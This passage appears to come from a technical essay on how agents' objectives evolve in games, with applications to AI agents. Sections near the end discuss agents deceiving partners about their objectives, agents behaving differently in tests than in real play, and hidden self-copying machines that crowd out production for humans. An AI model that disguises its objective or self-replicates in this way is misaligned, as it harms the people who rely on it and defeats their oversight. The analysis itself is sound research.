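This threshold is one half for a selfish agent and one quarter for a full altruist (α = 1). If the partner hunts stag 45 percent of the time, a selfish agent hunts hare, while an agent with a care weight of 0.12 hunts stag. A small difference in objectives can therefore change which equilibrium a pair reaches, which could not happen in the smooth games with a single equilibrium.

Suppose each agent starts with a random probability of hunting stag and gradually shifts it towards whichever action currently serves its objective better. If all starting points are equally likely and both agents adjust at the same rate, two selfish agents end up hunting stag half the time, a selfish agent and a full altruist about 79 percent of the time, and two altruists about 92 percent. The average payoffs in these three pairings are 1.5, 1.79 and 1.92, respectively. Altruists therefore invade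 a selfish population and take it over, even though an altruist never earns more than its partner once their behaviour has settled.

If every agent starts out nearly certain that its partner will hunt hare, all pairs end up hunting hare and earn 1, so altruists have no advantage. They also have none if every agent starts out confident that its partner will hunt stag, because all pairs then earn 2. The game and the objectives are the same in all three cases, so whether altruism looks successful depends on what agents expect of their partners when learning begins.

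A further problem is that conventions based on an agent's type can determine which objective does better. Suppose residents hunt stag with each other but hunt hare with anyone whose objective is unfamiliar. Every mutant then earns 1 while the residents earn 2, whatever the residents' objective is. If residents instead hunt hare with each other and stag with newcomers, the mutants earn more. Both patterns are equilibria for the same objectives. If one equilibrium that favours the mutant is enough to make a resident objective unstable, then even a population of selfish stag hunters counts as unstable, because its members could conceivably switch to hare among themselves.

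Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, avoid this by comparing payoffs only in what they call focal states, where residents treat each other as they did before the mutants arrived. Stag hunters are then safe because no mutant can earn more than 2, but hare hunters remain vulnerable to mutants that find a better way to play with each other.

### The secret handshake

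Arthur Robson's *Efficiency in evolutionary games* (1990) turned that vulnerability into a general argument about games with several evolutionarily stable strategies that yield different payoffs. In what is known as the *secret handshake*, a mutant carries a signal that does not lower its payoff, and it plays the more efficient strategy with partners that carry the same signal. With all other partners, it plays as the residents do. Among hare hunters, the mutant would hunt hare with residents and stag with other mutants, so it would lose nothing against residents and gain 1 whenever it met another mutant.

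Robson's mutants inherit strategies. In 2007, Eddie Dekel, Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya studied selection on objectives in a model that, as Tu and Juang describe it, allows every possible preference. When agents can see each other's preferences, an objective can itself serve as the signal. The argument that inefficient populations cannot last has four premises:

1. Any objective can arise by mutation.
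2. Agents can recognise each other's objectives before they act.
3. Mutants can act towards residents as residents act among themselves, and residents then respond to them as they would to each other.
4. When two mutants meet, they settle on a better outcome than the residents reach.

By the first three premises, the mutants match what the residents earn from each other. By the fourth, they earn more than that when they meet other mutants, so their average is higher. An outcome can therefore be stable only if it is efficient, which in a symmetric game means that no other strategy would earn more if both agents used it. Possajennikov (2004), in *Two-Speed Evolution of Strategies and Preferences In Symmetric Games*, reached the same conclusion for agents who know each other's preferences.

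In the prisoner's dilemma, an objective can let mutants cooperate with each other while defecting against selfish residents, without any extra signalling device. The residents defect against each other and earn 0. A mutant whose objective subtracts 1.5 whenever it defects on a cooperator still defects against a resident, because cooperating would give it −1. Mutual cooperation between two mutants is an equilibrium, because each gets 1 and would get only 0.5 after the penalty if it defected.

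Mutual defection is also an equilibrium between these mutants, because their objective turns the prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. If they start out defecting, neither has an incentive to switch to cooperation alone. The fourth premise is therefore an assumption about how the mutants learn, and it doesn't follow from their objective alone.

In his simulations, Possajennikov found that agents with "reciprocal" preferences often achieved cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although the journal version describes this cooperation as temporary. It probably breaks down because reciprocators and agents who always cooperate both earn 1 in a cooperative population, so unconditional cooperators can become common by chance. A selfish mutant then earns 2 from each of them, and defection returns.

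### A handshake in the hawk-dove population

The population with 10/13 fighters is inefficient, so by the argument, some mutant should be able to invade it. One such mutant treats the residents as a selfish agent would and shares the prize with its own kind. It earns more than the selfish agents and replaces them, but it yields to fighters, who take 4 from it each time. The population ends up two-thirds fighters, with a mean payoff of 0.667, the same as under turn-taking.

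A mutant that instead copies the fighters does much better. It fights the fighters, takes the prize from selfish agents, and holds back only with its own kind. Against residents, it earns what a fighter earns. Against a mutant, another mutant earns 2, a fighter earns −1, and a selfish agent earns 0. The mutant earns more than both other types throughout its spread, so it takes over and the mean payoff rises to 2.

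An objective that produces this behavior is harder to find. When its partner holds back, the mutant must share if the partner is a mutant and take everything if the partner is selfish. If its objective ranks only what happens in the game, the mutant must be exactly indifferent between sharing and taking. If it preferred sharing, it would stop fighting selfish partners, who would then start fighting it.

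In equilibrium theory, an indifferent agent can take whichever action the argument requires. An indifferent learner has no reason to learn to share, because its objective doesn't reward sharing over the alternatives. A bonus for sharing with agents of the same type would solve this, and Heller and Mohlin include preferences about the partner's type in an extension of their model. The simulations that ended with hawkish and selfish types might have lacked either a mutant with such a bonus or a learning process that could lead two of these mutants to share.

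### Why spite can be stable and unstable

The efficiency result seems to contradict the finding that spite is stable in games of strategic substitutes. In the two-firm market, spiteful residents with a care weight of −1/3 each sell 0.375 and earn 0.094, but they would each earn 0.125 if both sold 0.25. A handshake mutant would sell 0.375 against residents and 0.25 against other mutants like it.

No single care weight produces both choices, because selling 0.375 in reply to 0.375 requires a weight of −1/3, while selling 0.25 in reply to 0.25 requires a weight of 1. Any agent altruistic enough to cooperate fully with its own kind therefore also sells less when it faces a spiteful rival. As a result, models limited to care weights exclude the mutant that would destabilize a spiteful population.

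A spiteful population is stable against mutants with any other care weight, but not against mutants that want only to match their partner's output. If such a mutant and a spiteful resident take turns adjusting, both end up selling 0.375, so the mutant earns as much as the residents do. Two such mutants have no reason to leave an output they already share, and they earn more than the residents if that output is between 0.125 and 0.375. DiGiovanni and colleagues recover the predictions of the narrower models by taking the complexity of strategies into account.

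Even where the handshake works, it spreads slowly at first. If one firm in a thousand is a mutant that cooperates fully with its own kind, the mutants' average advantage over the spiteful residents is only about 0.00003. A rare spiteful mutant in a selfish population has an advantage of about 0.009, because it gains from nearly every rival it meets. In a small population, a single handshake mutant has no advantage at all until a second copy appears by chance. Handshake mutants can invade an inefficient population, but such a population might last a long time first.

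The handshake can also fail. Heller and Mohlin describe two problems that Karl Wärneryd, Karl Schlag and others found in the version with signals. Residents may already use every available signal, leaving none for the mutants, or they may respond to an unfamiliar signal in a way that makes the mutants earn less than the residents. The first problem is less serious when objectives serve as signals and any objective can arise, because there are so many possible objectives. The second problem contradicts the third premise.

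An agent might also use deception to look like a cooperator and then defect. In Heller and Mohlin's model, agents inherit both preferences and a level of cognitive sophistication. Higher levels carry a larger fitness penalty, but an agent with a higher level has some chance of deceiving a partner with a lower one. If it succeeds, the deceiver sees the partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about the deceiver's next action. Otherwise, each agent sees the other's preferences.

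In this model, except in specially constructed games, a stable population must play efficiently in every match, even when deception takes little effort and always works on less sophisticated partners. Agents of equal sophistication can't deceive each other, so mutants at any level of sophistication can still recognise their own kind and cooperate.

In their model, however, efficient play is stable only if an agent would gain less by departing from it than the effective cost of deception. This is the lowest ratio, among the higher levels of sophistication, of a level's cost to its probability of deceiving the least sophisticated agents. If defecting on a cooperator gains 1, and a level with a cost of 0.3 deceives such agents half the time, the effective cost is at most 0.6 and cooperation is unstable. The result applies to games in which some action can hold the partner below the cooperative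 payoff. Two stag hunters gain nothing by defecting, so hunting stag is stable however low the cost of deception is.

An efficient outcome can also be unstable when nobody deceives anyone. Tu and Juang study separate populations whose members can see each other's preferences. With two populations, an efficient outcome is stable if each player would strictly lose by changing its action alone. With three or more populations, mutants from several of them can sometimes destabilise such an outcome together, even if every joint change of actions hurts at least one of them, because a type that loses in one kind of match may make up for it in others.

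### Learners that pursue efficiency and fairness

A handshake mutant gains only when it meets another handshake mutant, and the theory does not explain how the two learn to cooperate. The fairness-mediated team learners studied by McAvoy and colleagues avoid both limitations in many games, because their selfish partners are led towards cooperation as they learn.

Each agent in the study had a strategy made of five probabilities of cooperating: one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. In the main simulations, agents started with random strategies and played a game that continued after each round with probability 0.999. At each learning step, an agent considered changing one of its five probabilities by up to 0.1. A run ended when neither agent had accepted a change for 10,000 steps. For the prisoner's dilemma, the researchers ran each pairing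 100,000 times.

At each step, a team learner pursued a larger sum of the two payoffs, rather than a smaller gap between them, with probability

ω = exp[−(π_1 − π_2)² / 2s²]

where π_1 and π_2 are the two payoffs and s is its tolerance for inequality. In the standard prisoner's dilemma s was 0.1, so a gap of 0.1 gave a 61 percent chance of pursuing the sum, and a gap of 0.3 gave about 1 percent. The team learner therefore soon stops making sacrifices for a partner who does not return them.

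To find out which rule selection favours, McAvoy and colleagues measured what each earned against itself and against the other after a given number of learning steps, and put these payoffs into the replicator dynamic. In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, the result depended on how long agents learned before selection acted:

- With fewer than about 20 steps, selfish learning took over. Team learners had already borne the cost of cooperating, and their partners had not yet responded.
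- With somewhat more steps, whichever rule was common enough at the start won.
- After about 60 steps, team learning took over from any starting share.

When a selfish learner met a team learner, the selfish learner earned at least as much as the team learner. Selfish learners still died out because they earned so little with each other. A rare team learner earns more with selfish residents than they earn with each other, so unlike a handshake mutant, it has an advantage even before it meets its own kind.

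The pattern extends to games where agents do best by taking turns. In a variant of the prisoner's dilemma, each agent earned 3 from mutual cooperation but averaged 4 if they took turns defecting while the other cooperated. Two selfish learners typically failed to cooperate at all. A selfish learner and a team learner usually learned to take turns, although neither had been told that they would earn more that way.

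In the stag hunt, even two team learners could get stuck hunting hare, an outcome that is perfectly fair and that neither can improve alone. But like the altruists in the earlier calculation, they were less likely to end up there. With enough learning, team learning took over in the stag hunt and in every version of the prisoner's dilemma.

Selfish learning can survive in games where selfish agents already reach efficient outcomes. In the snowdrift game, team learners took over when sharing yielded more on average than taking turns. When taking turns yielded more, two selfish learners tended to reach an efficient outcome, though one of them might always get the worse role. Selfish learning could also survive in the hero game, in which a pair does best if exactly one of them cooperates but each would rather be the one who does. Selection depends only on a type's average payoff, so unequal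 shares do not put a type at a disadvantage if both roles are equally common. The hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 lies on the boundary between the two snowdrift cases, because sharing and taking turns both yield an average of 2.

The comparison somewhat favored the team learner because the researchers chose its tolerance for inequality separately for each game, usually picking the value that earned it the most against a selfish learner. They report similar results with a single value across their main examples. Agents also had to judge reliably whether a change in strategy would serve their objective, which is easier in a two-player game with known payoffs than in a large simulated world.

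The contest also included only two learning rules. A partner that never learns can exploit the team learner's concern for fairness. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which students played 60 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against a computer program without knowing what it was. One program used an extortionate strategy, which rewards cooperation but keeps most of the gain. Based on the program's published probabilities, a student who always cooperated would average about 0.19 euros a round and the program about 0.37. If the student always defected, both would average about 0.10.

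Simulated selfish learners learned to cooperate fully with the extortionate program and earned the higher payoff. Simulated team learners did not, because cooperating widened the gap between the two players' payoffs. The students behaved more like team learners. Their cooperation rate stayed near one third against the extortionate program but rose from 31 to 85 percent against a generous program that offered the same financial incentive to cooperate. Selfish learners would therefore have an advantage in a population with many extortionate agents, but the contest between the two learning rules did not test this.

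## When objectives are hidden or partly visible

A spiteful firm gains because its rival cuts output, and a handshake mutant gains by recognising its own kind. Both effects require agents to tell objectives apart. If every partner is new and anonymous, an agent can learn only how partners behave on average, so its own objective doesn't affect what the next partner does.

In the two-firm market with k = −1, selfish firms each sell 0.333 and earn 0.111. A spiteful mutant with a care weight of −1/3 sells more. It earns 0.12 if its rival can see the spite, because the rival then sells less. A rival that can't see the spite keeps selling 0.333, so the mutant sells 0.389 and earns 0.108, less than the 0.111 a selfish firm would earn against the same rival.

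When objectives are hidden, selfish mutants can also invade the populations that were stable under full visibility. Among spiteful firms, which earn 0.0938 each, a selfish mutant sells less and earns 0.0977. Among altruistic teammates (k = 1/2), who earn 0.469 each, it puts in less effort and earns 0.473. Once selfish agents have taken over, the firms earn more than before (0.111 each), but the teammates earn less (0.444 each). In these games, hiding objectives removes both the harmful spite and the useful altruism.

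### Why selfishness is stable when nobody can see it

Ok and Vega-Redondo (2001), in *On the Evolution of Individualistic Preferences*, proved a general version of this result. Their proof covers a society that splits into groups to play, under any process in which types with higher material payoffs grow faster. If agents can't see each other's types and the number of groups is large, selfish objectives are locally stable (they recover from small disturbances) in essentially any standard environment. They are also globally stable in a large set of environments.

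Alger explains a related theorem that allows almost any continuous objective to appear as a mutant. The theorem assumes a *Bayesian Nash equilibrium*, in which each type does what is best on its own objective against the population's mix of behaviour. While mutants are rare, nearly every partner is a selfish resident, and the residents' action is already a best reply to itself in material payoff. A mutant that takes an action outside the set of best replies earns strictly less, and no partner changes its behaviour to make up the loss. A mutant can therefore earn as much as the residents only by choosing an action that a selfish agent might also have chosen. Alger calls such a mutant a *behavioural alike*, and the theorem does not rule it out.

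Jeffrey Ely and Okan Yilankaya similarly concluded in 2001 that the population's overall mix of actions must be a Nash equilibrium of the material game, as if everyone were selfish. DiGiovanni and colleagues cite both 2001 papers for the point that evolved objectives can move play away from such an equilibrium only if agents have information about each other's objectives.

Matching must also be random. *Homo Moralis* (Alger and Weibull, 2013) shows that if hidden types meet their own kind more often than they would by chance, a mixture of selfishness and morality is stable instead.

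The population has to be large because a mutant in a small population can shift the average that everyone else adapts to. Suppose 50 firms with k = −1 meet in random pairs, and one of them raises its output by one unit. The others respond only to average output, and each cuts its own by about 0.007. With four firms the cut would be 0.125, and with two it would be 0.5, the same as under full visibility. Some of the commitment effect therefore remains in a small population even if nobody can identify the mutant.

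Continuity matters because a tiny share of mutants could otherwise change the residents' behaviour abruptly. In Alger's stag hunt example, the residents enjoy killing stags so much that a shared stag is worth 4 to them, and hunters may choose stag never, always, or with probability 1/4. If everyone chooses 1/4, the residents are indifferent between stag and hare, so this is an equilibrium. If a few mutants that always hunt hare then enter, stag becomes slightly worse than hare, and the residents must switch to hunting stag either never or always. If they could choose any probability, they would only need to raise theirs to about 0.2525 when mutants make up 1 percent of the population.

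Heller and Mohlin point to two further exceptions, which arise when agents learn imperfectly or selection works imperfectly. In a model by Astrid Gamba, players may hold false beliefs about situations that never arise in their play, and objectives other than material payoff can then evolve even if they are completely hidden. An AI agent that has stopped exploring could hold such false beliefs. Heller and two co-authors found that several biases can survive together when selection does not always favour the type with the higher payoff, because each bias roughly compensates for the errors the others cause.

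### Fighters that nobody can recognise

In the hawk-dove game, an agent that always fights earns as much as selfish agents do if they can't see its objective. With a prize worth 4 and an injury that subtracts 6, selfish agents fight with probability 2/3, so any partner of theirs averages 0.667 whether it fights or yields.

If fighters become more common by chance, the selfish agents meet more aggression and respond by fighting less. When fighters make up a share h of the population, the selfish agents restore the balance by fighting with probability

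(2/3 − h) / (1 − h)

When half the population are fighters, for example, selfish agents fight one third of the time. Every agent still faces a 2/3 chance that its partner will fight, and both types still earn 0.667. Selection therefore has no effect on the share of fighters, which drifts.

The fighters' share stops drifting upward at two thirds, because by then the selfish agents always yield and can't compensate any further. If fighters reached 80 percent, they would average 0 while selfish agents averaged 0.4, and selection would reduce the fighters' share again.

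Visible fighters do much better than hidden ones. They gain from the start and settle at about 77 percent of the population, where the mean payoff is only 0.154. Hiding objectives keeps the mean at 0.667 because agents cannot single out fighters and yield to them. But while objectives are hidden, measuring behaviour would not reveal how many agents would fight any opponent, because about 44 percent of encounters end in a fight whether fighters make up none of the population or two thirds of it. If objectives became visible when two thirds were fighters, selfish agents would yield to every fighter they met. The mean payoff would immediately drop to about 0.519, and selection would begin to favour the fighters.

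### When recognition is rare

Real agents' objectives are probably between fully hidden and fully visible to other agents. Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya studied this range using *observability*, the probability p that an agent knows its partner's objective before it acts. They found that only efficient outcomes can be stable when p is at or near 1. When p is zero, stability depends only on the material game.

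A strict Nash equilibrium, in which any agent that switches alone does strictly worse, can be stable when preferences are hidden but lose its stability even if agents only very rarely get a signal that fully reveals their partner's preferences. *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"* (Pardo, 2017) calls this result from the original paper surprising.

This can happen in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0. Suppose everyone defects and earns 0, and a handshake mutant appears whose objective has a large bonus for cooperating with partners it recognises as its own type. It still earns 0 against residents. When two mutants meet, each recognises the other with probability p. Cooperating subtracts 1 from an agent's payoff and adds 2 to its partner's, so each mutant earns p on average. This gives mutants an advantage for any p above 0, although the advantage is tiny while they are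 rare.

In the stag hunt, the same kind of mutant needs p to be above one half. If only one of two mutants recognises the other, it hunts stag alone and gets 0, while its partner hunts hare and gets 1. If both had hunted hare, each would have got 1. One-sided recognition therefore lowers the joint payoff in the stag hunt, although it raises it in the prisoner's dilemma.

Low observability also makes it harder to keep a cooperative population stable. Some reciprocators cooperate with unidentified partners and defect on anyone they recognise as selfish. A selfish mutant among them earns 2 when unrecognised and 0 when recognised, or 2(1 − p) on average. The residents earn 1, so the mutant can invade if p is below one half. The agents that cooperate only on recognition are safe from selfish mutants at any p, because they never cooperate with a selfish partner, but they earn only p on average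 among themselves.

These calculations assume that a signal is either perfect or absent. Pardo shows that if the signal is almost uninformative, every strict Nash equilibrium is stable, no matter how often agents receive it. Recognition errors explain much of the difference from the perfect-signal case. Suppose a mutant recognises its own kind 90 percent of the time but mistakes a resident for a mutant 1 percent of the time, and loses 1 by cooperating with it. Almost all of its partners are residents at first, so its losses from mistakes exceed its gains from recognising other mutants until mutants make up about 1.1 percent of the population.

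### Partial visibility in the externality game

If the possible objectives are care weights, selection changes gradually with observability. Suppose both agents know each other's objectives in a share p of encounters, and neither does in the rest. The residents have care weight α and take action a, and a mutant has a slightly higher care weight.

When objectives are hidden, only the mutant's own action changes, and each unit of change alters the mutant's payoff by −α·k·a. This direct effect is the same when objectives are fully visible, but the partner then also moves by R′ units for each unit the mutant moves, so the total effect per unit is (R′ − α)·k·a.

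The mutant also moves further when its partner can see it. Its first adjustment changes the partner's action, which leads the mutant to adjust again, and so on. The successive adjustments add up to 1 + R′² + R′⁴ + …, or 1/(1 − R′²) times the first one. Selection stops when the gain from visible encounters balances the loss from hidden ones:

p(R′ − α) / (1 − R′²) = (1 − p)α, where R′ = k(1 + α)/2

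Setting p = 1 gives α = R′, the condition for full visibility, and p = 0 gives α = 0. With m = 1, the solutions in between are as follows:

| Observability p | Care weight, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Care weight, k = −1 | Payoff, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.333 | 0.469 | −0.333 | 0.094 |
| 0.75 | 0.238 | 0.462 | −0.279 | 0.097 |
| 0.5 | 0.150 | 0.456 | −0.213 | 0.101 |
| 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.450 | −0.127 | 0.106 |
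| 0 | 0 | 0.444 | 0 | 0.111 |

Reducing observability from 1 to 1/2 cuts the teammates' altruism by more than half, but the firms' spite by only a little over a third. The firms' reaction slope is −(1 + α)/2, so a less spiteful firm responds more strongly to its rival, which sustains the reward for spite. A less altruistic teammate responds less strongly, which weakens the reward for altruism.

The balance condition guarantees only that very small changes in the care weight bring no gain. For the team at p = 0.5, larger changes bring no gain either. The residents earn 0.4555, while a selfish mutant and a mutant with a weight of 0.3 each average about 0.4548.

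The exact values depend on who knows what. Suppose instead that each agent recognises its partner independently and can't tell whether its partner has recognised it. A mutant then expects its partner to respond with probability p, and the condition becomes α = pR′, which gives

α* = pk / (2 − pk)

At p = 0.5 the team's weight is 0.143 and the firms' weight is −0.2, both close to the values in the table. Heifetz and colleagues also report that their general method for finding which preferences survive can be adapted to imperfectly observed preferences.

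### Learning an objective from play

In most of these models p is a given number, but for AI agents it depends on what they can find out about each other. In defence of full visibility, DiGiovanni and colleagues cite results on rational learning by James Jordan (1991) and by Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993). These results concern players who meet repeatedly and update their beliefs by Bayes' rule.

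Kalai and Lehrer's theorem mainly requires that a player's initial beliefs not rule out anything that can actually happen in the game. When this holds, the player learns to predict the course of play, and play approaches an equilibrium of the repeated game. Most reinforcement learners hold no explicit beliefs of this kind, so the theorem applies to them only by analogy.

Predicting a partner's moves is also easier than identifying its objective. Suppose a teammate with k = 1/2 and m = 1 replies to an effort of 0.667 with an effort of 0.722. If objectives can differ only in their care weights, this single reply is enough to identify the teammate's objective. The best-action formula gives a slope of (0.722 − 0.5)/0.667, or 1/3, which corresponds to a care weight of 1/3.

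A selfish agent that overestimates the basic return by 0.111 would give exactly the same reply as the altruist. A second observation can distinguish them. If the partner's effort rises to 0.681, the altruist replies with 0.727 and the overconfident agent with 0.726. Noise in learning could easily hide such a small difference. Once both agents have settled, their actions stop varying, so further play adds no information.

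Agents with different objectives sometimes behave identically. In the prisoner's dilemma, agents with care weights of 0 and 0.4 both defect against everyone. In the stag hunt, a full altruist and a selfish agent will both hunt hare if they expect their partners to do so. An observer could distinguish these two only by hunting stag often enough to see which one switches to stag first, and this would lower the observer's own payoff in the meantime.

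A partner may also choose its moves to influence what the observer learns. A patient selfish firm could sell 0.4 in every round until its rival had learned to sell 0.3. It would then earn 0.12, the same as a spiteful firm. Heller and Mohlin refer to a literature on such *strategic teaching*. A learner that cares only about its current reward would not keep selling 0.4, because its best response to a rival selling 0.3 is to sell 0.35. Spite is therefore less valuable as a commitment when the other agents can plan far ahead.

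### Reading code, weights and prompts

Software agents might be able to inspect each other directly. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe this as a source of commitment that humans lack. They cite Moshe Tennenholtz's *program equilibrium* (2004), in which each player submits a program that can read the other player's program before choosing a move.

A simple program for the prisoner's dilemma cooperates if its partner's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies earn 1 each. If one player switches to a different program, the other player's program defects and the switcher earns at most 0, so neither gains by switching. This works even if the programs don't care about each other and both owners are selfish. But the cooperation is fragile, because an irrelevant edit to one program would end it. Emery Cooper, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer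 have studied more robust versions, in which a program simulates its partner instead of comparing code.

A short program shows exactly what an agent will do, but a neural network's weights are much harder to interpret. Hadfield and Koh argue that even if AI agents are optimisers, nobody can be sure what they are optimising. Training on human ratings and written principles shapes a language model's behaviour, and developers can add system prompts that are usually hidden. A prompt that a partner can read may therefore reveal only part of the agent's objective. Researchers disagree about whether current language models have stable preferences.

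Access to an agent's weights could still be useful to a partner who can't interpret them. The partner could run a copy of the agent in many situations and measure its reactions. In the externality game, a partner needs to know only the reaction slope to predict how a care weight will affect play. The method assumes that the agent behaves the same way in the tests as in the real game.

In practice, agents may know much less than this. The Agent2Agent protocol, an emerging standard for communication between AI agents, requires an "Agent Card" that lists details such as the agent's provider, version and capabilities. Ao and Wu (2026) point out in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* that such disclosure does not yet certify the agent's constraints. They also cite evidence of persistent stylistic differences between the outputs of different AI systems, which would let an agent guess which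 system its partner is, but not with certainty.

Failure to recognise objectives can also harm the people who build or buy machines. Hadfield and Koh describe a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes in which machines can produce either goods for humans or copies of themselves. Some mutant machines tend to copy themselves faster. If buyers can't perfectly distinguish them from machines that work properly, the mutants spread until human consumption falls to zero in every stable equilibrium. Their objective can spread while hidden because it affects the number of copies directly, without needing to influence a partner's play.

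### The incentive to deceive

An agent whose objective partners reward has a reason to reveal it, and other agents have a reason to imitate that agent. In a population of reciprocators who earn 1, a selfish mutant averages 0.4 and fails if they recognise selfish agents with probability 0.8. If a disguise lowers that probability to 0.4, the mutant averages 1.2 and can invade. Observability therefore evolves along with the objectives. Ao and Wu describe an argument by Arthur Robson and Larry Samuelson that successful signals attract mimics, which make the signals less informative and may set off an unending cycle of new signals and new mimics.

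In Heller and Mohlin's model, cooperation is stable only if the effective cost of deception exceeds the gain from defecting. This is because a mutant that fails to deceive its partner can still cooperate like everyone else, so the failure does it no further harm. If extra sophistication lowers the mutant's payoff by c and it deceives a partner with probability q, its average payoff is 1 + q − c. That is more than the residents' payoff of 1 whenever the effective cost, c/q, is below 1.

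When deception carries little penalty, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable. Universal defection is also unstable, because inefficient outcomes are unstable in this model too. The game therefore has no stable population.

Deceivers and honest agents can coexist in special games. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population of rock-paper-scissors players with several levels of sophistication. Agents at the same level play the ordinary equilibrium, in which each move is equally likely. More sophisticated agents beat simpler ones, but their greater sophistication reduces their fitness by as much as their winnings raise it.

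The efficiency result relies on the assumption that equally sophisticated agents always see each other's preferences correctly. This is hard to justify for AI agents, because two copies of the same system may be equally able to deceive yet unable to read each other's weights.

### A visible commitment that selects against its users

An agent can also make a visible commitment without revealing its objective. Ao and Wu study people whose preferences are hidden but who choose an AI system that others can see. Each person chooses either a *moral AI*, the paper's term for one that can only cooperate, or an unconstrained AI, which leaves the choice to its user. The two users then play a prisoner's dilemma through their AI systems.

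Some people are selfish, and the others are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and cooperate if they think their partner is likely enough to do so. In Ao and Wu's illustration, mutual cooperation gives each player 3, mutual defection gives each player 1, a lone defector gets 5 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Conditional cooperators add a bonus of 3 to mutual cooperation in their own objective, so they cooperate with a stranger only if the stranger is at least 50% likely to cooperate.

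Suppose 40 percent of people are conditional cooperators. Without the moral AI, they are too rare to trust each other, so everyone defects and earns 1. Once the moral AI is available, some of them adopt it. Other conditional cooperators see the commitment and respond by cooperating, but selfish people see it too and defect. In equilibrium, 70 percent of the conditional cooperators adopt it, and the material payoffs are:

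| Person | Average material payoff |
|---|---|
| Conditional cooperator with the moral AI | 1.20 |
| Conditional cooperator with an unconstrained AI | 1.56 |
| Selfish person | 2.12 |

On average, everyone earns more than before, but selfish people gain the most. The adopters accept a lower material payoff than other conditional cooperators because they also value mutual cooperation itself. When that value is counted, they find the two systems equally attractive.

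Preferences then evolve slowly according to material payoffs. Conditional cooperators become less common, which makes the moral AI less attractive. By the time they make up one sixth of the population, nobody uses the moral AI, and everyone defects again and earns 1. If the moral AI had never existed, the share of conditional cooperators would have stayed at 40 percent, because selection does not act on preferences that never affect behaviour.

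Ao and Wu contrast this with AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks's argument that unconstrained systems may outcompete constrained ones because they have more profitable actions available. In Ao and Wu's model, the constraint gives the moral AI its value, and the constraint disappears because it changes the population that wanted it.

When partners' AIs are less visible, conditional cooperators decline more slowly and stop declining sooner. If each person sees a partner's AI with probability one half, selection against conditional cooperators stops when they make up one third of the population instead of one sixth. An unreliable constraint has the opposite effect. If the moral AI leaves its user free to defect 10 percent of the time, partners still trust it enough to cooperate, and the user keeps some freedom of choice. People therefore continue to adopt it when conditional cooperators are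 rarer, and selection against them stops only at about 15.5 percent.

The result depends on the moral AI cooperating with everyone. A commitment helps its holder only if partners respond in a way that benefits the holder, and a selfish partner's best response to guaranteed cooperation is to defect. A program that cooperates only with its own copies gives selfish people a reason to adopt it too. Ao and Wu find a similar effect when people can refuse to interact after seeing a partner's AI. In one equilibrium, everyone chooses the moral AI and refuses to interact with anyone who doesn't, so both types earn 3 and selection favors neither.

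But the right to refuse can also leave conditional cooperators worse off. Suppose refusing gives both people 0.5, and conditional cooperators are only 10 percent of the population, few enough that they would otherwise stop using the moral AI. There is then another equilibrium in which they all adopt it and refuse everyone else. Their material payoff averages 0.75, because nine in ten of their encounters end in refusal, while selfish people, who keep defecting against each other, average 0.95. Selection again favours the selfish type, although this time nobody exploits the conditional cooperators.

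## Who meets whom, and who is ranked against whom

Selection favours selfishness when objectives are hidden, matching is random and the population is large. The previous section kept the last two conditions nearly fixed, but developers can change both. If agents meet their own type more often than they would by chance, selection favours objectives that make them more cooperative. If only a few agents compete for places in the next generation, selection favours spite. Neither effect requires agents to know each other's objectives.

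### Matching like with like

*Assortment*, written σ, measures how much more likely than chance an agent is to meet its own type. For a very rare mutant, σ is the probability that its partner is another mutant. Random matching in a large population gives σ = 0. If a training program pairs each agent with a copy of itself in a quarter of its games and with a random agent in the rest, σ is 1/4, no matter how rare the agent's type is. An agent that plays only against copies of itself has σ = 1.

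In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull proved that selection on hidden objectives then favours agents that maximise

(1 − σ)π(x, y) + σπ(x, x)

Here π is the material payoff, x is the agent's own action and y is its partner's. The first term is the payoff the agent gets, and the second is the payoff it would get if its partner also took action x. At σ = 0 the agent is selfish, and at σ = 1 it does whatever would be best if everyone did the same. Alger and Weibull call an agent with this objective *homo moralis* because the second term resembles Immanuel Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to follow the same rule.

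Suppose all residents have this objective and take action x, while a few mutants take a different action, z. A mutant meets a resident with probability 1 − σ and another mutant with probability σ, so it earns (1 − σ)π(z, x) + σπ(z, z) on average. This is the residents' own objective, evaluated at z instead of x. The residents already chose the action that maximises it, so a mutant that acts differently can't earn more. The residents don't need to know about assortment or mutants, as long as the weight in their objective is σ.

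Alger states the theorem for games with a continuous range of strategies and continuous payoffs. In these games, the moral objective resists every continuous objective except its behavioural alikes, the mutants that might choose the same action. Under the 2013 definitions, any objective that leads to distinguishable behaviour is also unstable.

In the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 1, −1, 2 and 0, a moral agent cooperates only if the assortment σ exceeds one half. A rare cooperator among defectors gets 1 from each fellow cooperator and −1 from everyone else, which averages 2σ − 1. This is an instance of *Hamilton's rule* from biology, by which selection favours helping when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the loss to the helper. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, which is exactly the threshold here. At an assortment of 1/4, both types of agent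 would still defect, because the game has only two moves.

A little assortment does much more in the hawk-dove game with a prize of 4 and an injury of 6. Residents with the moral objective fight with probability

2(1 − σ) / [3(1 + σ)]

At σ = 0, agents fight with the familiar probability of 2/3 and earn 0.667 on average. At σ = 1/4, they fight with probability 0.4 and earn 1.52, about three quarters of what mutual restraint would give. A rare mutant that always fights would average 2 against these residents, but a quarter of the time it meets another mutant like itself and loses 1, so its overall average is only 1.25.

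In the externality game, the moral objective leads everyone to choose

a = m / [2 − k(1 + σ)]

A population with care weight α would choose the same action if α were equal to σ. With m = 1, the results for the team and the two-firm market are:

| Assortment σ | Action, k = 1/2 | Payoff, k = 1/2 | Action, k = −1 | Payoff, k = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.667 | 0.444 | 0.333 | 0.111 |
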